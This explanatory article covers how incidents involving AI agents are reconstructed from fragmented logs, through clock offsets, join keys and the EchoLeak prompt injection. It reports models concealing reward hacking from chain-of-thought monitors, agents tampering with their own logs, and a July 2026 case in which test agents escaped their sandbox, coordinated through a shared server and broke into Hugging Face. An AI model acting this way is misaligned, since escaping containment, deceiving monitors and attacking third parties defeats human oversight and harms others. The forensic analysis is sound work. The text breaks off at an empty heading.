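# Fragmented audit logs in AI systems and the reconstruction of incidents

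## What records does an AI system leave, and who holds them?

An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone can later check what happened. Audit logs are standard in banking, medicine and computer security. They have become important in artificial intelligence with the spread of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by calling on software tools, with little human supervision. When an agent leaks a customer's data, breaks into a server or sends a machine the wrong way, investigators use the surviving records to try to work out what happened, in what order and why. This is called incident reconstruction.

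Different parties often hold the records of a single incident. The company that trained the model may have the text in which the model worked out its plan, a cloud provider may have the network traffic logs, and the machine's owner may have the camera or brake readings. Records are fragmented when they are stored or reviewed in separate places with no reliable link between them. The harm this causes depends on whether each record contains something the others lack.

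A reasoning record is the stored text that a language model produces while it works towards an answer or an action, often called its chain of thought. It is usually part of a transcript, a larger file that contains the inputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output of one whole agent run. An infrastructure log is a record that networks, servers, cloud services or identity systems write independently of the model. A sensor log contains physical measurements or machine states, such as camera images, speed or braking.

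### Following one action through the records

*Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, gives an example that shows where an agent's action begins. A user reports that a login test fails after the system has been up for an hour, and asks the agent to find the cause and fix it. After some first steps, the model returns a block of reasoning, then a short progress note that an expired token never gets refreshed, then a tool call with its own identifier. The tool call names a file-editing tool and gives the path of the file, auth.py, with its new contents.

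So far nothing has changed outside the model, because a tool call is a text request that the application around the model has to carry out. Suppose auth.py sits on a company's cloud server and decides who can open a warehouse gate. When the application connects to the server, network equipment records the time, the two addresses and the volume of data. An identity system records which credential the application presented. The server records that a file changed and a program restarted. If the edit was faulty and the gate now opens for anyone, a sensor on the gate records each opening.

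An investigator who starts from the open gate has to trace this chain backwards by matching records from different machines. The machines' clocks may disagree, and the records may share no identifier. The server log does not contain the prompt. The transcript ends with whatever the tool returned, perhaps a single line confirming the edit, and does not mention the gate.

Infrastructure logs have a further weakness, which security researchers call the semantic gap. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, illustrates it with web agents. The log records a click on a certain region of a page, but an investigator needs to know that the click landed on the "approve" button. A transcript can often supply that meaning, which is a good reason to have both records.

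### Who holds what

Who holds the records depends on who fills each role in the supply chain. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines these roles. A developer builds the model or other parts of the system. A deployer runs the system and serves it to users. A compute provider supplies the hardware, and a tool provider maintains the outside service that the agent calls, such as a flight-booking site. One company can fill several roles or only one. Microsoft, for example, deploys OpenAI's models in its own products without having developed them.

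These roles determine who can see what. The deployer generally has access to all the agent's outputs and, in principle, all its inputs, though it may choose not to collect the inputs out of respect for users' privacy. The tool provider sees only the part of the exchange that involves its own service. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the two to keep different activity logs, their term for records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. The deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's log gives more insight into the effects of the tool itself. For example, a booking site's log might show forty purchases from one account in a minute, but the instruction behind them would be in the deployer's log. Tool providers also have a reason of their own to keep logs, because they can study them to redesign their interfaces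 against abuse.

The scheme works best with a single deployer in the middle. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware bypasses deployers. A user may also assemble an agent from several deployers' systems, so that none of them necessarily has the whole transcript. Agents can also start other agents, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no way to determine when one had done so. They offer their logging measures as options and leave feasibility to further research.

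The table follows the order of the warehouse example.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show | Usual custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning record | The plan, assumptions and goals that the model put into words | Whether those words match what drove the action; whether the action took effect | Developer; the deployer may have only a summary or an encrypted copy |
| Rest of the transcript | What the agent read, what it asked a tool to do, what came back | Effects that the tool did not report | Deployer |
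| Tool provider's log | Requests that reached the service and what the service did with them | The user's prompt and the agent's earlier steps | Tool provider |
| Network, cloud and identity logs | Connections, times, credentials, use of computing resources | The purpose of a connection; often, whether a person or an agent used the credential | Cloud provider, or the deployer as its customer |
| Log of the server that the agent reached | Files changed, programs started, data read | What instruction lay behind the request | Owner of the server, who may be an affected third party |
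| Sensor log | What a machine or its surroundings physically did | Why software issued the command | Owner, operator or manufacturer of the machine |

### Matching causes to records

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) begin with the explanations an investigator has to choose between. They model their approach on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a crash through a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits to an individual's slip. They propose three kinds of cause for incidents involving AI agents.

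System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (instructions the developer supplies with every use) and the scaffolding (code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Even the developer can find it hard to tell how these factors caused a problem. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, may have caused the problem in combination.

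Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular situation. For example, a customer-support agent may give sound advice when it can look up a customer's orders, but generic advice when the order system rejects its request because of a rate limit.

The last kind, cognitive errors, covers failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook part of the existing code, or misunderstand subscriptions and so never write the code for recurring bills. It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable flaws and don't claim that agents have human-like mental states.

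One event can have causes of all three kinds. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them. Poor input filtering is a system factor, the planted text is a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to tell that text from its user's wishes is a cognitive error.

Ezell and colleagues call for three categories of information to test such explanations. Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. System documentation and access includes design documents, change logs, the exact version and settings, and, where necessary, access to the model for a rerun. Tool information covers which tools the agent had, what it did with them, their state before and after, and any errors.

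They also map each item to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and tool information can help identify only contextual factors, and change logs only system factors. Three items in the activity log can help identify every kind of cause: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps and identifiers.

Fragmented records make incidents harder to explain because each party may hold only part of the evidence. A tool provider that knows its service was down can test only one contextual explanation. The developer has the change logs but may not know which permissions the user granted or which software libraries were on the user's computer. Even a full activity log can have gaps. If an agent works through a browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

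Outsiders have much less information. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, take their cases from news articles and lack activity logs, system details and tool information. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025) in which the same autonomous vehicle has two accidents with similar harms, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A coarse classification would treat both as the same sort of collision, but camera images and braking data could distinguish them.

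### What public information left open about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues try out the framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs, a security group, showed that an attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot's underlying model reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

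Public advisories explain what happened but support only a partial account of why. Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered the malicious input nor caught the harmful output, but its design is not public. The attacker's text reached an inbox that Copilot could read, but little is known about what sort of text would trigger the failure. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

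The two explanations suggest different repairs. If the model mistook the email for instructions from its user, clearer marking of outside text might help. If it had already identified the commands as malicious, better marking would do little, and developers would need to look instead at how the model ranks instructions from different sources. Ezell and colleagues list the records that would help distinguish between the explanations: the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences and for the patch. The same records would help outsiders judge whether the patch was adequate.

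To meet such needs, they advise developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the other components, along with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and an identifier for the model or component. An incident report could contain less, such as a redacted log, the exact system version, non-sensitive settings and basic facts about the tools, with the fuller record available to investigators on request. Developers should also keep a change log for every new model version and give investigators secure access to the model, since a faithful rerun requires the same version in the same environment.

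Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a default period that the custodian can extend if an investigation becomes necessary. They cite as a model Anthropic's 2025 practice of keeping logs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its usage policies. Logs could be kept longer from the outset when the stakes are higher, as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's accounts or views weapon-related content. Some approved customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict eligibility rules so that fewer incidents, especially misuse, occur under these agreements. Without regulation, these proposals depend on companies adopting them voluntarily.

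For attacks on agents, Pustozerova and colleagues propose a longer list of records, adding every read from and write to the agent's memory, the chain of delegation from person to agent to agent, and the messages that agents exchange. They would also record the identity behind each tool call, because an agent may act with its user's permissions or under its own identity. They recommend that custodians save as much as possible of the context, meaning all the text available to the model, in a tamper-resistant form, since manipulated context may vanish when the run ends. The scheme is preliminary and based on expert opinion. It leaves open how to store so much data efficiently and which items should be mandatory in a report.

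### How far to trust the reasoning record

A reasoning record may state in plain words why an AI system took an action, but the stated reason may not match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, citing a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They also cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's models wrote about reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) before they engaged in it. In one evaluation, an agent openly wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. But when developers put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, for example by penalising talk of reward hacking, models can learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

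An investigator has to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how much to trust a clean-looking chain of thought, and that information is in the developer's own documentation. What the reasoning includes is also stronger evidence than what it omits. For example, a written plan to skip the tests, followed by skipped tests, strongly indicates what happened, but if the tests were skipped and the reasoning never mentions them, the omission proves little.

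Pustozerova and colleagues raise the worse possibility that a compromised agent manipulates its own logs to conceal its actions. They give no figures for how often this happens, and describe attacks on forensic methods as largely unexplored for AI agents. They still want every reasoning token (a token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) saved, because reasoning traces can help identify attacks that target the reasoning itself. An infrastructure log that the agent cannot alter is the obvious cross-check.

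### When the deployer never receives the reasoning

Many deployers use a model through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests to the developer's servers. The response may not include the model's reasoning. In late 2026, no setting of Anthropic's API returned the raw chain of thought. Customers could get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, even that was omitted by default. In the auth.py example, the reasoning block and the progress note would both arrive blank unless the customer had changed the setting. On several models, a request to reveal the reasoning in the answer itself may be refused.

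The customer receives the full reasoning in encrypted form, in a field called the signature. The customer's software sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from where it stopped. In *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that the session logs Anthropic's coding agent had saved to the user's disk contained a 600-character signature and no reasoning text.

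Other large developers have similar arrangements. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning through its API, and supplies a summary only to customers who ask for one. The response includes a count of reasoning tokens, so a deployer's log can show how much the model reasoned but not the reasoning itself. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each step of a Gemini model's thought carries an encrypted signature, while the readable summary is optional and may be empty. Anthropic once gave wider access. Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary.

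Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, but an investigator may need a minor remark that a summary leaves out. Encryption divides control of a record, because the deployer holds a file that is encrypted with the developer's key. Customers with a zero-retention agreement at OpenAI receive the encrypted reasoning by default, so that they can pass it to later calls. If OpenAI then keeps nothing, the customer's copy could be the only one, and a customer who deletes it as clutter would destroy the reasoning record without having read it.

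Rerunning the incident only partly solves this problem. An investigator can start the agent again and let it generate new reasoning, but both companies restrict experiments on the original run. With Anthropic's newest models, changing an earlier message makes the reasoning blocks after it fail a check, and the API may reject the request. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning that comes after an edit to the conversation. An investigator who suspects that a malicious instruction in an email caused the incident therefore cannot test whether the agent still goes wrong with that instruction deleted and the original reasoning kept.

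Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to hosting the company's open-weight models, recommends returning the raw chain of thought with each response unless the request excludes it. A deployer who runs gpt-oss can store the complete reasoning alongside the tool calls it led to, and read it without anyone else's key.

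## Why can separate records not simply be merged after an incident?

Even if a deployer has stored all of the model's reasoning, that record covers only part of an incident, because the network and sensor logs come from other machines. Merging all the logs into one file and sorting them by time may pair the wrong events or put them in the wrong order, and the mistake can't be detected from the merged file alone.

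In a hypothetical warehouse with twenty carts, a language-model agent issues instructions such as "take this pallet to bay 12". A server called the command gateway breaks each instruction into small commands (turn, slow down, stop) and radios them to the carts. It logs 40 commands a second across the fleet. One morning, cart 7 hits a shelf. The company that runs the agent holds the transcript, the gateway's supplier holds the command log, and the cart's manufacturer holds the log of speed and braking. An investigator wants to know whether a command made the cart brake and, if so, why it braked too late.

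### No shared identifier

A join key is a value, such as a request identifier, that appears in two records and shows they concern the same event. The warehouse's records have no join key. The transcript numbers the agent's tool calls, but the gateway gives its commands new numbers and lists each cart by a radio address that changes whenever the cart reconnects. The cart's log contains its serial number but no command numbers.

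Separate logs may have no value in common by which to match their entries, a problem older than AI agents. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, a 2006 manual from the US standards agency, explains that programs often log only a few pieces of information for efficiency, which can leave two logs without a shared value. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a post on a software engineering blog, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to email a quarterly report to the finance chief. The chat window, the agent, the email tool and the email provider each give the request a different identifier. Three of the four logs are years older than the agent, and nobody designed any of them to fit together. The engineers end up joining the logs on the user's identity and the approximate time.

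Approximate times are unreliable for matching a cart's braking event to a command when the gateway logs 40 commands a second. If the investigator knows only that the cart's clock agrees with the gateway's to within 3 seconds either way, the event could fall anywhere in a 6-second stretch containing 240 commands. In the blog's scenario, the chat log and the agent's log are several hundred milliseconds apart. Even an uncertainty of 300 milliseconds either way would leave the warehouse investigator with 24 candidates. Because commands are 25 milliseconds apart, the clocks would have to agree to within about 12 milliseconds to leave just one. An identifier that travelled with each command from the agent to the cart would let the investigator match the records without relying on the clocks, but someone has to build it in before the accident.

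### Clocks that disagree

Merging records by timestamp can put events in the wrong order if there is a clock offset, which is a difference between the times two clocks show at the same moment. The gateway logs a stop command at 10:00:05.0, and the cart logs braking at 10:00:03.5. These timestamps put the braking 1.5 seconds before the command, which would suggest that the cart's own obstacle sensor triggered the brakes and that the agent's command came too late to matter.

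But the cart's clock is 3 seconds slow. On the gateway's clock, the cart braked at 10:00:06.5, a second and a half after the command. The command now looks like the cause, but the delay needs explaining. At 2 metres a second, the cart would have rolled 3 metres during that delay. An engineer who trusted the raw times would take the obstacle sensor apart, when the corrected times point to the radio link as the place to start. An investigator who knows only that the clocks may differ by up to 3 seconds can't tell which to examine first, because the cart could have braked anywhere from 4.5 seconds before the command to 1.5 seconds after it.

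Power grid blackouts are well-documented examples, since many companies record the same few seconds. In the logs of the North American blackout of August 2003, some simultaneous events had timestamps as much as seven minutes apart, according to ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*. Investigators needed three months to reconstruct the sequence. In 2023, Robertson and Boston, two veterans of the US power industry, compared this with a 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, where precisely synchronised sensors allowed a team to do the same job in eight hours. The two blackouts also differed in other ways, so the sensors may not explain all of this very large gap.

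Better clocks have not solved the problem. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power on that date, and the association of European grid operators appointed a panel of 49 experts. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the exact sequence was difficult to determine because many events had happened within a very short time and not all the data had accurate enough timestamps.

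Finding the offset once may not be enough, because clocks also drift. Liston (2012), in *Incident-response without NTP* (NTP is the protocol computers use to synchronise their clocks), calculates that an error of 0.001% puts a clock out by nearly a second a day. A reader wrote in that ordinary computer hardware is about ten times worse. Cart 7's clock could fall 3 seconds behind in three and a half days at Liston's rate, or in about eight hours at the reader's.

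Liston also compares sample logs from two web servers with the log of the firewall in front of them. One server's timestamps are ahead of the firewall's by 6 hours, 23 minutes and 10 seconds at every request, partly because of a time zone difference, so a single correction aligns the two logs. The other server's lead varies by up to seven seconds within a burst of five requests, so no single correction can align its log with the firewall's.

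Timestamps for the same event can differ even when the clocks are accurate, because systems may record different moments. In an example from NIST, a web server timestamps a request when it has finished handling it, whereas a firewall may log the same request on arrival. In the 2003 blackout, timestamps from different areas did not match, partly because some of the recording computers had a backlog, according to Modern Power Systems.

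### What order can be proved without a common clock?

An investigator can establish part of the order without trusting any clock. The method comes from Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, a computer science paper of 1978. Lamport defines a relation called "happened before" by three rules:

- If two events occur in the same process, meaning one machine or program whose events form a sequence, the earlier one happened before the later one.
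- The sending of a message happened before the receipt of that message.
- If event *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if these rules put neither before the other. This means only that neither could have affected the other through the messages in the system, and the events need not be simultaneous. Lamport later wrote that the idea came from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first.

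Suppose the cart's log records the arrival of the stop command in enough detail to identify it. The gateway sent the command before the cart received it, and the cart received it before braking, so the command came before the braking, whatever the clocks showed. Without the log entry for the arrival, an investigator cannot make this inference. Lamport's relation covers every message a system sends, but an investigator can use only the messages that were logged.

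Messages in both directions also put limits on the clock offset. Suppose the cart acknowledges the command, and the two logs contain these lines:

| Event | Gateway's log | Cart's log |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway sends the stop command | 10:00:05.0 | |
| Cart receives it | | 10:00:03.4 |
| Cart brakes | | 10:00:03.5 |
| Cart sends an acknowledgement | | 10:00:03.6 |
| Gateway receives the acknowledgement | 10:00:06.8 | |

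The command can't have arrived before it was sent, so the cart's clock must be at least 1.6 seconds slow. The acknowledgement can't have arrived before it was sent either, so the clock is at most 3.2 seconds slow. The investigator can therefore be certain that the braking came after the command, but can only place the delay between 0.1 and 1.7 seconds.

The order of events also doesn't establish what caused them. If one event happened before another in Lamport's sense, it could have affected the other, but it may not have. For example, the cart may have received the stop command and then braked because its bumper touched the shelf.

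One person's action can lead to another's through a conversation that no machine records. In the warehouse, a worker might see the cart swerve and shout to a colleague, who presses a stop button. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The second request may get the earlier timestamp because the phone call took place outside the system. To prevent this, Lamport suggests either having the caller pass on the first request's timestamp, so that the friend can ask for a later one, or using physical clocks that are synchronized closely enough.

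Software that merges logs tends to hide these uncertainties because it prints one line below another, so every pair of events appears to have an order. Lamport's paper shows that many complete orderings can fit the same events, because the events determine only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unordered.

### Different levels of detail

Even if the records were matched correctly and the clocks were perfect, the records would still describe the accident at different levels of detail. The instruction "Take this pallet to bay 12" is one line in the transcript, but if the trip lasts half a minute and each cart gets two commands a second, it produces sixty lines in the gateway's log. The cart records its speed once a second, so a half-second swerve between two readings does not appear in its log. Robertson and Boston describe a similar limit in power grids, where newer sensors can record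 events that a conventional control system would have missed.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sorts agent logs by where they are recorded. Some logs follow a whole run, others capture single calls to a model or tool, and others capture messages between agents or systems. A log of single calls may contain every input and output without showing which calls belonged to the same run. Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence.

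They also warn that automatic merging is risky because records with the same structure may have different meanings. In the gateway's log, "stop" means that the gateway has sent a command, while in the cart's log it means that the wheels are no longer turning. A program that treated these as the same event would report that the cart stood still as soon as the gateway sent the command.

### Gaps that compound

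So far every log has been complete. Suppose instead that the transcript covers 95% of events, the gateway's log 90% and the cart's log 80%. If the losses are independent, about 68% of events appear in all three records (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80), and almost one in three is missing from at least one. Only one event in a thousand (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20) is missing from all three, so the investigator nearly always has at least one record of an event.

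Real gaps are rarely independent, because the trouble that leads to an accident often disrupts the logs as well. For example, a jam in one aisle makes the agent send more commands, so the gateway's logging falls behind, and the collision then damages the cart's recorder. In the extreme case, where the losses overlap completely, the share of events that appear in all three records rises from 68% to 80%. However, 5% of events are missing from every record, fifty times as many as with independent gaps, and they are likely to be the ones around the collision.

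Records of the Iberian blackout had gaps of this sort. S&P Global reported that the power loss itself had caused the Spanish grid operator's measuring equipment to fail. The owners of some power plants that shut down before the blackout told the panel that they had no fault recordings, so the panel could not identify why those plants had disconnected.

Operators also create gaps on purpose when they log only a sample of requests to save storage. If three systems each log one request in ten and choose independently, only one request in a thousand appears in all three logs. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics* argues against sampling for this reason, since the discarded request may be the one that a customer disputes a month later.

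The same post describes a gap specific to agents. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the surrounding software may cut or summarise the older parts. A complete transcript then differs from the text the model worked from. In the warehouse, the transcript might contain a warning that an aisle was blocked, even though the software had cut that warning by the time the model sent cart 7 there.

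### Records that expire or stay out of reach

Custodians also delete their records on different schedules. Suppose the cart overwrites its log after three days, the gateway's supplier keeps commands for 30 days, and the agent's operator keeps transcripts for 90. All three records exist together for only three days. An investigator who starts on day 40 can see from the transcript what the agent asked for, but has no record of what the gateway sent or what the cart did.

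Surviving logs may refer to components that have since changed. In another scenario from tianpan.co, a customer asks about a refund that an agent issued six days earlier. The log identifies the agent, but engineers have since edited its prompt four times, replaced the model and rebuilt the index of documents it searched. The engineers can establish that the agent issued the refund, but not why.

Records can be deleted before investigators finish collecting them. Lusa (2025) reported that collecting data on the Iberian blackout took five months and about 150 formal requests. The Portuguese and French grid operators supplied their data promptly, but data from third parties in Spain was harder to get, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. A log kept for only 90 days would have been lost well before the collection was finished,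 unless someone had suspended its deletion.

AI companies have commercial reasons to restrict access too. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes tools that rebuild a failed model's state from recovered files. Researchers developed these tools partly because full access to a proprietary system is not guaranteed. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, requires that investigators be able to trace events across organisations without seeing proprietary internals. Records also lose information in ordinary office work. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that people routinely copy an agent's output into emails, reports and ticketing systems, which strip the metadata that linked it to a particular run. The paper treats incomplete records as normal for investigators.

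In the warehouse, restricted access and the lack of a join key make each other worse. The gateway's supplier might agree to release the one command that concerns the collision but not the other 239, because they reveal how its routing software works. Without a join key, however, the investigator has to see all 240 to identify the right one.

### Separate reviews that each find nothing wrong

The companies might instead review their own logs and exchange conclusions. Each then truthfully reports no fault. The agent's operator finds that the agent sent a stop command as soon as a camera showed the cart drifting towards the shelf. The gateway's supplier finds an acknowledgement 1.8 seconds after the command, within its 2-second limit. The manufacturer finds that the brakes came on a tenth of a second after the command arrived.

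The agent's designers had assumed that a cart would begin to brake within half a second of a command. The cart took a second and a half, and rolled 3 metres in that time. The accident happened because the designers' assumption did not match the supplier's limit, and no company's log contained both. If each company reviews only its own part, nobody is responsible for adding up the delays.

tianpan.co makes this argument about agent logs in general. The owner of each log believes that it is in order, and is right, but nobody is responsible for the combined view until a customer or regulator asks for it. This is a practitioner's reasoning from an imagined case. It gives no measure of how often separate reviews miss a cause, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a better test.

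An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *HANSARD* describes "attribution laundering", in which an attacker spreads the steps of an attack over more agents than the attack needs. Under a simple test of responsibility, an agent is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without its action. Because spare agents can take over any step, no agent meets this test, and a reviewer who examines the agents one at a time will clear them all.

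### Can investigators match records by content?

A skilled investigator can often match records without identifiers or accurate clocks by comparing their contents. In the warehouse, the radio network may have kept a list of which cart had which address at 10:00. That list would cut the 240 candidates to about twelve commands for cart 7, and perhaps only one of those is a stop command. Liston uses the same approach to match the web servers' requests to the firewall's entries, because both logs show a series of connections from one suspicious address.

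Matching is easiest within a single record. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, reports that an investigator can often trace the chain from a user's request through the agent's reasoning to a tool call if the whole chain lies within one session. *Auditable Agents* reports experiments in which actions and responsibility could be partly recovered even when conventional logs were missing.

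The method depends on details that are distinctive and appear in each log. Suppose the gateway repeats the stop command every half-second until the cart acknowledges it, and the log contains four identical commands. Investigators can't tell from the content which one the cart obeyed. The answer affects the repair, because the radio link was slow if the cart obeyed the first command, but had lost two messages if it obeyed the third.

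Merging records can also lead to circular reasoning. An investigator may align the two logs by assuming that the cart braked in response to the stop command. The aligned logs will then show the braking just after the command, but this isn't evidence that the command came first, because the investigator assumed that order.

Investigators can get around this by aligning the logs on events that nobody disputes. One of Liston's readers uses the automated password-guessing attempts that servers constantly receive, which leave traces in several logs. The warehouse investigator could use the cart's routine stops from the same morning. Suppose that in each of fifty routine stops, the braking is timestamped in the cart's log 2.9 seconds before the gateway's command. The cart can't have obeyed a command before the gateway sent it, so its clock must be at least 2.9 seconds behind the gateway's. At the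 collision, the braking was timestamped only 1.5 seconds before the command. The cart therefore braked at least 1.4 seconds after the command, and 1.4 seconds later than usual. This holds as long as the clock did not drift much during the morning, and the fifty stops would also reveal any such drift.

Content matching works best when the two systems share many ordinary events and the disputed event is unusual. It can recover the broad course of even a very large incident, but it can't recover an event that no log recorded. According to Lusa, investigators had accurately reconstructed the Iberian blackout by August 2025, although the split-second order of some events remained uncertain.

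If the system includes a language model, even perfectly matched records leave some uncertainty. The model can produce different outputs from the same input, so *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* concludes that a complete reconstruction of the inputs can't guarantee a unique explanation of the agent's behaviour. The warehouse investigator may establish to a tenth of a second when cart 7 braked and still be unable to prove why the agent sent it down that aisle.

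## What did investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion have to piece together?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face had a log of what the intruder did but couldn't tell who it was. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning in its own files, but nobody there connected it with Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Both companies and a team of outside researchers later published reconstructions, which show what each set of records contributed and how much of the difficulty came from keeping the records separate.

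The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment without direct access to the internet. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal server that ran a program called Artifactory. They worked out how to leave messages for one another on the server, and then how to reach the internet through it. They found credentials online that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into Hugging Face's production systems, ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

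In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

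### What Hugging Face could see on its own

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), a language model sorts through the company's security data for signs of trouble, and the company noticed the intrusion by correlating several of these signs.

To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained attack commands from the log and so resembled an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The outside researchers later ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters.

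Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a fuller timeline from Hugging Face. It covers about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs the intruder had left on a code sandbox that was not one of OpenAI's test sandboxes. OpenAI describes a sandbox of this kind on the open internet, which a customer of the cloud provider Modal had set up and the agents took over. If the agents had worked from a machine that kept no logs, Hugging Face would have had a much less complete account.

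noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

| Day in July | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

Hugging Face was able to recover a total of 17,613 actions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports the same total. The true number may be higher.

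Investigators could not identify the attacker from the log. On July 16, Hugging Face still did not know which model the agents ran on and suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. Most of the agents actually ran on a model that hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known about.

### How the two inquiries met

On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Neither company yet had a reason to compare logs.

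OpenAI's own inquiry began with an unrelated alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the runs at 17:37. They found that the agents had been storing files in someone else's account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

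Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Those three items served as join keys. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the intrusion the next day.

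The agents had collected some credentials from public pages, where another intruder could have found them, so a shared credential did not prove that the same attacker was responsible. OpenAI says only that the overlap made a common incident possible. The hostname was much better evidence because it pointed to a particular server inside OpenAI. The agents had also used the same storage account in attacks on both companies, which connected two sets of events that had otherwise left traces on different machines.

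Nobody had designed these values to link records. They matched because the agents reused an account and because a responder thought to warn Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname. If Hugging Face already had it on July 17, a conversation about the attack itself, rather than about OpenAI's data, might have identified the attacker three days earlier.

Wijk and colleagues report that on July 10, before the break-in, Hugging Face's systems rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its address in the logs would not have looked suspicious on its own. The agents also sent some requests through other companies' services, which would have made the origin of those requests harder to trace.

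### What the transcripts added

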